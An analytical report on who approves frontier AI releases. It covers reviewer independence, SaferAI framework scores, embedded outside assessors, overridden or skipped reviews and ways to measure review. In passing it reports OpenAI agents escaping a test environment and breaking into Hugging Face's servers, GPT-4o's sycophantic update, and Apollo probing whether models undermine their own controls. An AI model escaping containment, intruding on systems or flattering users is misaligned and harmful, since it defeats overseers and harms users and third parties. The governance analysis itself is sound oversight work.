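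The third question is how the reviewer is paid, and especially whether the reviewer owns company shares. Suppose a reviewer owns $2 million of shares, a delayed launch would cut their value by 5%, and a disaster would cut it by 40%. Delay would cost the reviewer $100,000 and a disaster $800,000, so the reviewer gains on average from a launch unless the chance of disaster exceeds 12.5%. The shares also give the reviewer a reason to fear only disasters that lower the share price, not those that hurt only outsiders and leave the price unchanged. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. A company can also pay reviewers through a fund it doesn't control, an idea that researchers tested on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

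A reviewer's independence depends partly on what information they may see. A general right to "relevant information" is hard to check, because the product team may decide what is relevant. A log of every request, with the date of the answer and the reason for any refusal, is better evidence.

Reviewers also need staff and time. If seven committee members each spend two hours on a model, they spend 14 hours in total, while a team of 50 engineers working on it for six months spends about 52,000. The committee needs someone who can rerun the most important tests, though it doesn't have to repeat all of the team's work.

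The sixth question is whether the reviewer can stop a release, including by not responding. If a lack of response counts as approval, a team can weaken a committee's veto by sending the file the day before launch.

Reviewers who can't stop a release may still be able to speak outside the company. Their contracts should show who can cut material from a report and whether they may at least tell the public that the company cut something.

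The final test is whether the reviewer is protected afterwards, because a person who expects to lose a job, a reference or unsold shares may keep quiet. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic, in its May 2025 policy, promised to protect employees from retaliation for reporting breaches. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, in ways that could stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. No other company they studied made the second promise.

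### How one weakness can undo the rest

To stop a dangerous release, a committee must receive the evidence, understand it, be willing to object and be able to enforce the objection. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the committee stops about 66% of dangerous releases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

If the committee has only a 20% chance of receiving the evidence, that figure drops to about 15%. Perfect expertise, courage and authority would raise the figure only to 20%, but a 50% chance of receiving the evidence would raise it to about 36%. A company should therefore usually fix the weakest step first, even if another is easier to improve.

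At the imagined company, a committee with a firm veto might see no reason to use it if nobody told the members that one disguise was behind all six dangerous answers. Members who knew might still not use the veto if they hoped the executive who wanted the launch would reappoint them.

The steps affect each other, so the multiplication is only a rough guide. A team may answer questions faster when the reviewer can delay its launch. A strong answer can also partly make up for a weak one. Axon's board had no veto, but its members temporarily halted the Taser drone project by publicly resigning.

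### Four reviewers compared

The table applies the questions to Meta's chief AI officer, who comes closest to a business-unit head with sign-off, and to three bodies from the previous sections.

| Question | Meta's chief AI officer | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Axon's former ethics board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes them? | Meta | OpenAI's leadership, for renewable one-year terms | The nonprofit's board | Axon could dissolve the board |
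| Whom do they report to? | Meta's top management | The chief executive or a delegate | The nonprofit's board | Axon's management |
| How are they paid? | As an executive, probably partly in shares | As employees, probably partly in shares | Unclear | About $15,000 in a normal year |
| What can they see? | Anything in the unit | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, with more on request | Reasonable access to models, research and staff | What Axon chose to show them |
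| What staff and time do they have? | A large staff, but models to launch too | Members have other duties | Part-time directors who can borrow staff | Two official meetings a year |
| Can they stop a release? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Can they speak outside? | As an executive, for Meta | OpenAI doesn't promise to publish their advice | Proceedings are confidential | Yes, in public reports |
| What protects them afterwards? | No special protection known | No special protection known | The company doesn't appoint the nonprofit's directors | Most of their income came from elsewhere |

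None of the four does well on every question. Meta's chief AI officer has the most information and can stop a release, but is also responsible for the models' success. Axon's board was the freest to speak but had few other strengths. OpenAI's board committee has the best combination of power and distance from the executives, but it works in private.

A company can combine reviewers so that one covers another's weakness. OpenAI's advisory group could send its recommendations directly to the board committee, including any the chief executive rejected. The group would then be advising people who can stop a release, and the part-time directors would have full-time specialists to advise them.

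### What the published frameworks promise

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, published the most detailed comparison of these arrangements. They scored twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so they expected a young industry to score low.

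The median score for risk governance, which covers who decides, who challenges them and who checks both, was 20%. Anthropic scored highest at 49% and Cohere lowest at 7%. The results on individual criteria are more useful:

| Criterion | Result across the twelve companies |
|---|---|
| Rules for go/no-go decisions | Ten scored at least 50% |
| Executive risk officer | Median of 0% |
| Management risk committee | Median of 0%; G42 scored 90% |
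| Internal audit | Seven scored 0%; Microsoft scored highest, at 50% |
| Board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver scored 90%; nine scored 10% or less |
| Promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | All scored 0% |

Most companies had written down how they would decide on a release, but few had described anyone whose job was to challenge the decision. Ordinary companies have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, so AI companies wouldn't have to invent these roles. A company that combined the best governance commitment any of the twelve made on each point would have scored 75%.

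Some frameworks became less specific between versions. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three councils that might approve a model, while version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Because version 3.0 doesn't name the body, outsiders can't check who appoints or pays its members.

Stelling and colleagues stress that documents may not match practice. Their example is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a summary of the model and its test results) despite a commitment to share evaluation results. The scores also measure only whether a commitment exists, so a company could earn credit for an outside audit even if the auditor lacks the skill to find problems.

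SaferAI disclosed a possible conflict of interest of its own. It had helped write the framework for G42, the company that came third overall and the only one with a high score for a management risk committee. SaferAI's involvement doesn't make that score wrong, and it published its reasoning for every score so that others could check it.

The scores apply to 2025 and don't cover Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite or the frameworks that Meta and OpenAI published that spring. Comparing the companies today would require scoring their current documents.

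### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

A company can change its reporting lines without changing its published framework. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI's Preparedness team was broken up at the end of July 2026. That was weeks after OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times didn't withdraw its report. Constantin, whose article relied on it, acknowledged that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

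Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether this arrangement still counts as a Preparedness team.

The Safety Advisory Group relies on the testers' evidence, so it matters whether anyone still combines the separate teams' results. An agent that is only moderately good at biology might be more dangerous if it can also break into a laboratory's computers, yet separate teams might each report an acceptable result. OpenAI says all three leaders report to Jain, who could combine the results.

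Independence also depends on whether the testers' managers are responsible for launches. A head of safety is probably a better manager for them than a product executive, but it also matters who sets the head of safety's goals and budget. OpenAI could settle part of the dispute by publishing who assembles the evidence for each release. The company could also say who its Head of Preparedness is, since its May 2026 framework still lists that post among those that can propose changes to the framework.

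### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine it.

OpenAI has given little detail about its claim that the three safety researchers it fired broke its rules on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026), it referred to a "thorough investigation". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also denied that the dismissals were about speaking out, according to Chan (*OpenAI fires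 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable by people. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material, and he believes OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

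Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In their joint letter, Korbak and colleagues say the company gave her this access for recruiting, and that she asked to have it removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to act. They write that she then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three also deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

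Outsiders can't tell who is right without the investigation's findings. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the same sensitive information. A company also needs to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, or it would never share those secrets with outside evaluators. But if OpenAI did fire Korbak for how he spoke to an evaluator, other employees will probably tell evaluators less, even if he broke a rule.

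The letter describes a weakness that a company could fix in advance. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the work. Employees who work with an outside reviewer need written rules beforehand on what they may share and whom to ask when unsure. Before dismissing such an employee, the company could also show its evidence to a board committee and let the employee respond, which would protect honest staff without protecting leakers.

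### What outside rules require

Laws and official guidance leave companies a lot of freedom over who approves a release. The European Commission's Safety & Security Chapter goes furthest in dividing up the work. It calls for companies to assign four responsibilities:

- **Oversight** by the board or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** of the risks by executives, who can assign parts of the work to managers.
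- **Support and monitoring** by, among others, an executive who doesn't also run research or product development.
- **Assurance** that the process works, for example from a head of internal audit.

These resemble the three lines model with a board above it. The chapter also calls for giving these people enough money, staff, information and computing power, which covers several of the eight questions. It doesn't require the monitoring executive to approve each model, so a risk owner can still decide whether to release it.

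Oversight can also fall to a body with less power than its title suggests. OpenAI assigns oversight for EU purposes to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in Europe. A parent company normally chooses its subsidiary's directors. Someone judging this arrangement should ask who appointed the Irish directors, whether any of them work for the parent, and whether they could keep a model out of Europe after the parent had approved it.

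California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but they can choose their own approvers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the means to verify their claims. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Because specific commitments are easier to violate than vague ones, the fine could discourage companies from making the specific commitments that outsiders most need.

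New York's RAISE Act will take a similar approach from January 1, 2027. The Paypers, a financial news site, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The value of these audits will depend partly on their scope. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. Such a review could confirm that the right people had signed a file without detecting errors in it.

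In 2011, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, asked banks to subject their financial models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective, informed people who can get problems fixed. They wrote that this requires incentives to find faults, the competence to find them and enough influence to make the bank act. The regulators revised their guidance in 2026, but these three conditions are still a useful test for an AI company's reviewer. Moving a reviewer to another department isn't enough if that person lacks technical skill or nobody has to listen to them.

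### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Anthropic began with a team from METR in October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools.

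METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish than METR.

The redactions can hide how uncertain a company is about its claims. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Both versions put the best estimate below two, but only readers of the private one could see how close it was.

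METR has also reached conclusions that Anthropic presumably didn't want. In an October 2026 review, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their makers didn't intend, was probably low. But it attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples missing from the public version.

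Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. He also cites METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. He suggests that an accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to decline the audit.

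METR's criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that friendships haven't kept it from speaking out, although nobody knows what it would have written without them. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end METR's access, which a bank can't do to its government supervisor, and METR can't stop a release even while it has access. A contract with a minimum term, which only the board could end early, would make the arrangement more secure.

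OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge of employee-level access on September 12. Later that month, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that give the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense when a report would show attackers how to exploit a fault, but it needs a time limit so that the company can't postpone bad news until after a launch.

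In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish their own findings within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can study a handful of models, read the models' raw reasoning and examine some of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and manipulation. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused.

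OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company. If that restriction covers a model awaiting release, Transluce couldn't warn the public until after the launch. However, the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, and Transluce can take a dispute to it directly. The committee could act on a warning if the findings arrive before the launch.

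Transluce says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the work they will do, but argues that OpenAI seems to be retreating from that promise. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027.

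Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people from Apollo would spend four months at OpenAI, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. By December 4, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

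Apollo had secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If it hadn't, a final report that found no problem might have reassured readers even if Apollo had lacked the access to find one. Whoever approves a release should therefore receive the assessor's findings and a list of the evidence the assessor asked for but didn't get.

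## Overrides and releases that skip review

Even a well-chosen reviewer makes no difference if management rejects the advice, changes it before it reaches the decision-maker, or never asks for it. A decision-maker who overrides a reviewer at least knows what the reviewer thinks. If someone alters the reviewer's document, the decision-maker may not know that anyone objected. If the review is skipped, there is no advice to consider because the reviewer never saw the model.

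### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before launch, the model did well on sets of prepared questions and in a small user trial. But some of the experts who talk to each new model before release said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were vague about the problem, and OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have confirmed it. The company relied on the favourable results and launched the model, which it later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over the experts.

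The user trial was less independent than it looked because OpenAI judged it by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had used to help train the update. A model that had learned to please users would naturally get good ratings from them.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose 10,000 people try a model and ten of them are in a mental-health crisis. If the model gives all ten dangerous encouragement and they all rate it badly, its approval falls by only 0.1 percentage points. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and 0.1% of that would be 500,000 people.

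The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI also changed its release rules. The tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users, while tests for deception and made-up facts were mainly used to track progress. OpenAI said it would now explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and would block a launch over expert testers' doubts even when user trials looked good. It didn't say who would give the approval or how strong the doubts had to be to block a launch.

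OpenAI doesn't say the testers formally recommended against the launch, so this case is milder than if the chief executive had rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice, which OpenAI's rules also allow.

### Google's evaluation of Bard

In March 2023, two Google employees who reviewed AI products recommended blocking the release of Bard, the company's rival to ChatGPT, because they thought it wasn't ready, even with its safeguards. Their manager, Jen Gennai, then removed the recommendation and played down the risks, according to two people cited in Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a New York Times article. Google opened Bard to some users on March 21.

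Gennai, who led Google's Responsible Innovation group, gave a different account. She told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers weren't supposed to say whether it should go ahead, and that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". In Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), she added that the decision wasn't hers alone. She had sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with more safeguards and disclaimers. A Google representative said in Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023) that many people thought the company had released Bard conservatively.

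The two sides disagree about whether the edited document made the risks look smaller or larger. But in her explanation, Gennai defends removing the recommendation more than she denies it. If the senior leaders saw only her version, they may have approved the launch without knowing that both reviewers opposed it.

A manager sometimes has good reason to correct a reviewer's work, because reviewers make factual mistakes and the manager may know about safeguards they missed. The manager can put the corrections in a separate signed note and send it to the company's leaders with the original review. The leaders can then see the disagreement and question both sides. The company can also keep every version of the file so that an auditor can check who changed what.

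Google might have released Bard anyway. Kent Walker, its top lawyer, had already told a council of research and safety executives that the chief executive was pushing hard to release the company's AI. In a recording that the Times reviewed, Gennai summarised Walker's message as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Google had held back an earlier chatbot, Meena, in 2020 because it considered the risk too high, according to three people who knew about the decision. By 2023, it faced a successful competitor.

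### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review their most capable models. Microsoft says the board's procedures date to 2021 and that the companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in another product.

In 2022, Microsoft began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was not yet public. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that he had heard Microsoft didn't have the safety board's approval for the tests. He said the board learned of them from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

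Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied this in the same story, saying that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. Microsoft had earlier told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models".

Microsoft later contradicted the denial. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says that Microsoft confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing in India after the New Yorker published an investigation in April 2026, based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Microsoft confirmed that it had used GPT-4, but not that it lacked approval. Still, an approval given for the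 release in early 2023 may well have come too late to cover a test in 2022.

One of OpenAI's directors, Tasha McCauley, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman hadn't mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

Users in a small trial in one country are just as exposed to the model's faults as they would be after a full release, and in this case they didn't know they were testing GPT-4. But a team may sincerely consider such a trial research, which needs no release approval. A clearer rule would require a review before anyone outside the company uses a model, whatever the company calls that use. If a partner has its own copy, the contract needs the same rule, because the developer may have no technical way to stop a launch.

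Within one company, software can enforce much of this. The system that makes models available to customers can block any version without an approval number. Staff can also check the running models against the list of approvals every week and investigate any that aren't on it.

### Testimony about the safety board

The safety board came up again in spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the company's charitable mission. In a recorded deposition played for jurors, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the safety board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, as she understood it, she said no.

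In *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, Peters (2026) reports that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account didn't match Altman's. She then made sure the model went through the board.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, the Piedmont Exedra reported. If Molo and Murati meant the same model, as seems likely, they disagree on whether it skipped review. By Murati's account, the board reviewed it only because she made a call or sent a message, which no rule required her to do.

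OpenAI's reports to its own directors led to a similar dispute. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one.

OpenAI's *Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (OPB, 2026) reports that Altman defended his honesty in general terms, saying "I believe so" when asked whether he was trustworthy and conceding that there were probably times when he hadn't told the truth. Murati testified under oath, but she now runs a competing company, and a false statement about legal advice can also come from a misunderstanding. The trial was poorly suited to settling the matter, because the judge had told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence",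 according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

Written records would have settled both disputes quickly. Any exemption from review should come from the reviewer, in a signed document. OpenAI's current rules come close to this, because its Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. Directors should also receive approvals directly from the reviewing body.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board can't accept an executive releasing a model without review and misleading colleagues about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming that their version of the facts was true. His point still holds as a general rule, because a harmless outcome is weak evidence that skipping review was wise. If 2% of models have a serious hidden fault, a company that skips ten reviews has about an 82% chance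 (0.98^10) of releasing no faulty model. It may then conclude that the reviews were unnecessary.

A release that went through the board was not guaranteed a thorough review either. Toner said in her deposition that the board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

### Warning signs

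Signs of trouble often appear before a release, most obviously when the company sets the launch date before anyone has seen the test results. Fortune (2024) cited sources who said OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of the original GPT-4o before its launch that year. Nine days may be enough for a small change to a familiar model, so the length of testing matters less than whether the date could have moved if the tests had gone badly. One way to find out is to ask when a test result last delayed a launch.

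Labels that make a release sound minor or experimental deserve suspicion too. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be "fairly subtle" and didn't announce it in advance, but later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Google employees told Bloomberg that leaders decided the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment. Gennai said that label also limited what her reviewers could recommend. The team that wants the launch usually chooses the label, so the amount of review should depend on something harder to dispute, such as how many people will use the model and how differently it behaves from the last approved version.

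When it is unclear which releases require review, it can be impossible to say whether a team that skipped review broke a rule. Two Google employees told Bloomberg in 2023 that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, apart from Google Cloud's reviews and mandatory checks on sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. A team that skips a voluntary review may not have broken any rule.

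Pressure to shorten reviews is more ambiguous. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that after ChatGPT's success, Google proposed a "green lane" for assessing harms faster, and Meta employees circulated memos urging quicker approval of AI products. A fast route for harmless products gives reviewers more time for dangerous ones. But if the first product to use it is the riskiest and most valuable, the company probably built it for that product.

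The treatment of reviewers can also be a sign. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in 2023 that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems the company could fix later. In mid-March, weeks after launching its Bing chatbot, Microsoft laid off the remaining members of an ethics team that had recorded concerns about the chatbot. Natasha Crampton, who led the company's responsible AI work, said hundreds of employees were still working on ethics.

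Reviewers and directors shouldn't learn of a release from the public. Toner said she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the whole board had been extremely concerned about the lack of notice. A company where this happens once should check whether its reviewers and directors have missed other releases.

### A rule for overriding a reviewer

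Management needs some power to override an advisory reviewer, because reviewers can be wrong or too cautious. Without a procedure, though, a reviewer who loses the argument may have little left except resignation, which is how most of Axon's ethics board ended up temporarily stopping the Taser drones. A workable rule could have five parts:

1. One named executive signs the override. A group such as "senior leadership" can't sign.
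2. The executive writes down what the reviewer recommended, why they disagree, and what evidence would change their mind. The reviewer's original document stays attached, unedited.
3. The reviewer sends both documents to the board at least two working days before the release.
4. The override expires on a fixed date. To keep the model available after that, the company needs the reviewer's approval or a new signed override.
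5. Before that date, someone who took no part in the decision compares the executive's reasons with what has happened since the launch.

The committee at the imagined company wants two more weeks to look for other disguises like the one that drew six dangerous answers from the model, but the chief executive wants to launch on time. Under this rule, the chief executive would have to state in writing that the known disguise worked in 60% of attempts, explain why blocking it is enough for now, and limit access to customers whose identity the company has checked. The testers would keep searching after launch. If the override lasts 14 days, their results would arrive when the chief executive has to defend the decision again.

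The two-day notice period gives a board committee with the power to halt the launch enough time to meet and do so. If the board can only read the documents, the notice creates a record but doesn't let the board stop the launch.

A company can't recall a downloadable model once it is released, so an expiry date on an override doesn't help. An override for this kind of model should therefore require the board's consent beforehand.

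Signed reasons could become evidence against the company, and lawyers may object to them on that ground. But the Musk trial shows that a missing record can also hurt executives, who may have to defend their honesty years later. A record written at the time helps an executive who had good reasons.

The rule would not have prevented every failure in these cases. OpenAI might have recorded the testers' doubts about GPT-4o and launched anyway, since the favourable numbers would have looked like a good reason. The rule also can't apply to a model that the reviewer never sees, so the company needs to define clearly which models require review and have a release system that checks for approval.

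### Urgent fixes

The main practical objection is that such a rule would slow down repairs. OpenAI recognised the problem with GPT-4o on a Sunday. If it had been required to give the board two working days' notice, the first fix would have been delayed until at least Tuesday, while millions of people kept using the faulty version.

A short emergency route solves most of this. Withdrawing a model or switching off a feature should need no approval. Restoring an earlier version should need little, because the company has already approved it. Someone should still check that it doesn't bring back an old security flaw. A new fix, such as OpenAI's change to the model's instructions, should need a quick check by one reviewer from outside the product team who is on call at all hours. The full review follows within a few days, and the fix expires if the review doesn't take place.

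Suppose a fault harms 40 people a day. It would harm 200 people during a five-day review of the fix, but only about seven during a four-hour check. If the hurried fix has a 5% chance of introducing a new fault that harms 400 people before the later review catches it, that adds an average of 20, for a total of about 27. Releasing the fix after the short check is therefore much better, even if the full review would have caught every mistake.

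By the same calculation, waiting is better for an ordinary update. If the current version isn't hurting anyone, the quick route would still harm 20 people on average, and the company would gain only an earlier launch. The emergency route should cover only fixes for harm that is happening or about to happen. It should not be used to add new abilities or new groups of users, or to respond to a competitor's launch.

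Teams will still be tempted to call ordinary updates urgent fixes. The on-call reviewer should be able to reject that label, and the board should receive a list of every use of the emergency route. A team that declares an emergency every month either has unusually fragile products or is avoiding normal review.

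## Measuring whether review changes releases at AI companies

A company can give its reviewers a veto, protect their jobs and record every override, and still not know whether they change anything. The share of models they refuse is the easiest figure to collect, but it is hard to interpret. A low refusal rate could mean that reviewers approve models without real scrutiny, or that they are so demanding that engineers fix their models before submitting them.

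### Comparing the plan with the release

A more useful measure is how far the release differs from what the team planned before the review. The team writes down beforehand which version it wants to release, when, to whom and with which safeguards. Someone outside the team keeps this plan so that nobody can edit it, and later compares it with what the company released.

Suppose a company reviews 200 models in a year. Reviewers refuse two, and the company releases another 60 in a different form than planned. The refusal rate is only 1%, but 62 of the 200 decisions (31%) changed.

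Some of those changes will be trivial. If 45 of the 60 only corrected the documentation, then 15 releases had their safeguards, access or timing changed during review and two were stopped, together 8.5% of the total. The team may also have made some of these changes without prompting from reviewers, since engineers keep finding faults during a review. The record should therefore identify who first raised each problem. Without this kind of comparison, a count of cases such as Microsoft's shows only how much work the reviewers do.

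A review can change a release without improving it. A committee might demand a filter that blocks nurses' questions about overdoses but stops few people with bad intentions. A few months after the launch, someone should check whether the committee's conditions did any good.

Teams could also game the measure by asking for more than they want. A team that always meant to check its customers' identities could propose open access and then present the checks as a concession. An auditor could catch some of this by comparing the plan with the team's earlier design documents and emails.

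The comparison also leaves out problems that engineers fix before they submit a model. To measure those fixes, the company could run an experiment on models in a middle tier, where either the business-unit head or a committee could acceptably approve a release. It would tell a randomly chosen half of the teams at the start that a committee will review their model. The other teams would expect to need only their own head's approval. The same testers would then examine every model just before submission.

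If 20% of models had a serious fault when their teams expected a committee review, compared with 30% when their teams didn't, the expectation alone would be preventing faults. The company would need about 290 models in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference, and few companies could reach that number within a year.

### Why counting incidents rarely settles the question

Comparing the number of serious incidents with and without review usually can't show whether review prevents harm, because such incidents are too rare.

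Suppose 2% of releases lead to a serious incident without review, and 1% do with it. Halving the rate would be a great success. The number of releases needed in each group to detect it is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two incident rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if review really makes no difference (5% significance). The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power). With the two rates filled in:

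n = 7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ 0.01² = 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The company would need about 4,600 releases in total. At NVIDIA's pace of nearly one model or dataset a day, that would take about 13 years, and the models at the end would have little in common with those at the start. For a harm 100 times rarer, each group would need about 235,000 releases, so a company can't tell from its incident count whether its committee prevents catastrophes.

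Even with enough releases, comparing reviewed models with the rest could mislead, because companies send their riskiest models to a committee. Suppose 6% of those models would cause serious incidents without review and 3% do with it, compared with 1% of ordinary models. Review halves the incident rate of the riskiest models, but their rate is still three times that of the rest. Companies may also watch reviewed models more closely and so find more of their faults.

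Single incidents are still worth investigating, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. An investigator can ask whether the reviewers saw the relevant evidence, whether anyone objected, and what happened to any objections. One incident can be enough to reveal a faulty step in the review, but not how often that step fails.

### Planted faults and duplicate reviews

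Easier checks examine the reviewers' work directly. For example, a company can plant test cases, which are realistic files with a deliberate fault. Reviewers know that such files exist but not which ones they are. At the imagined company, a planted file might report six dangerous answers to 400 requests and show only in an appendix that all six came from the same disguise. The reviewers would pass if they asked how the failures were distributed.

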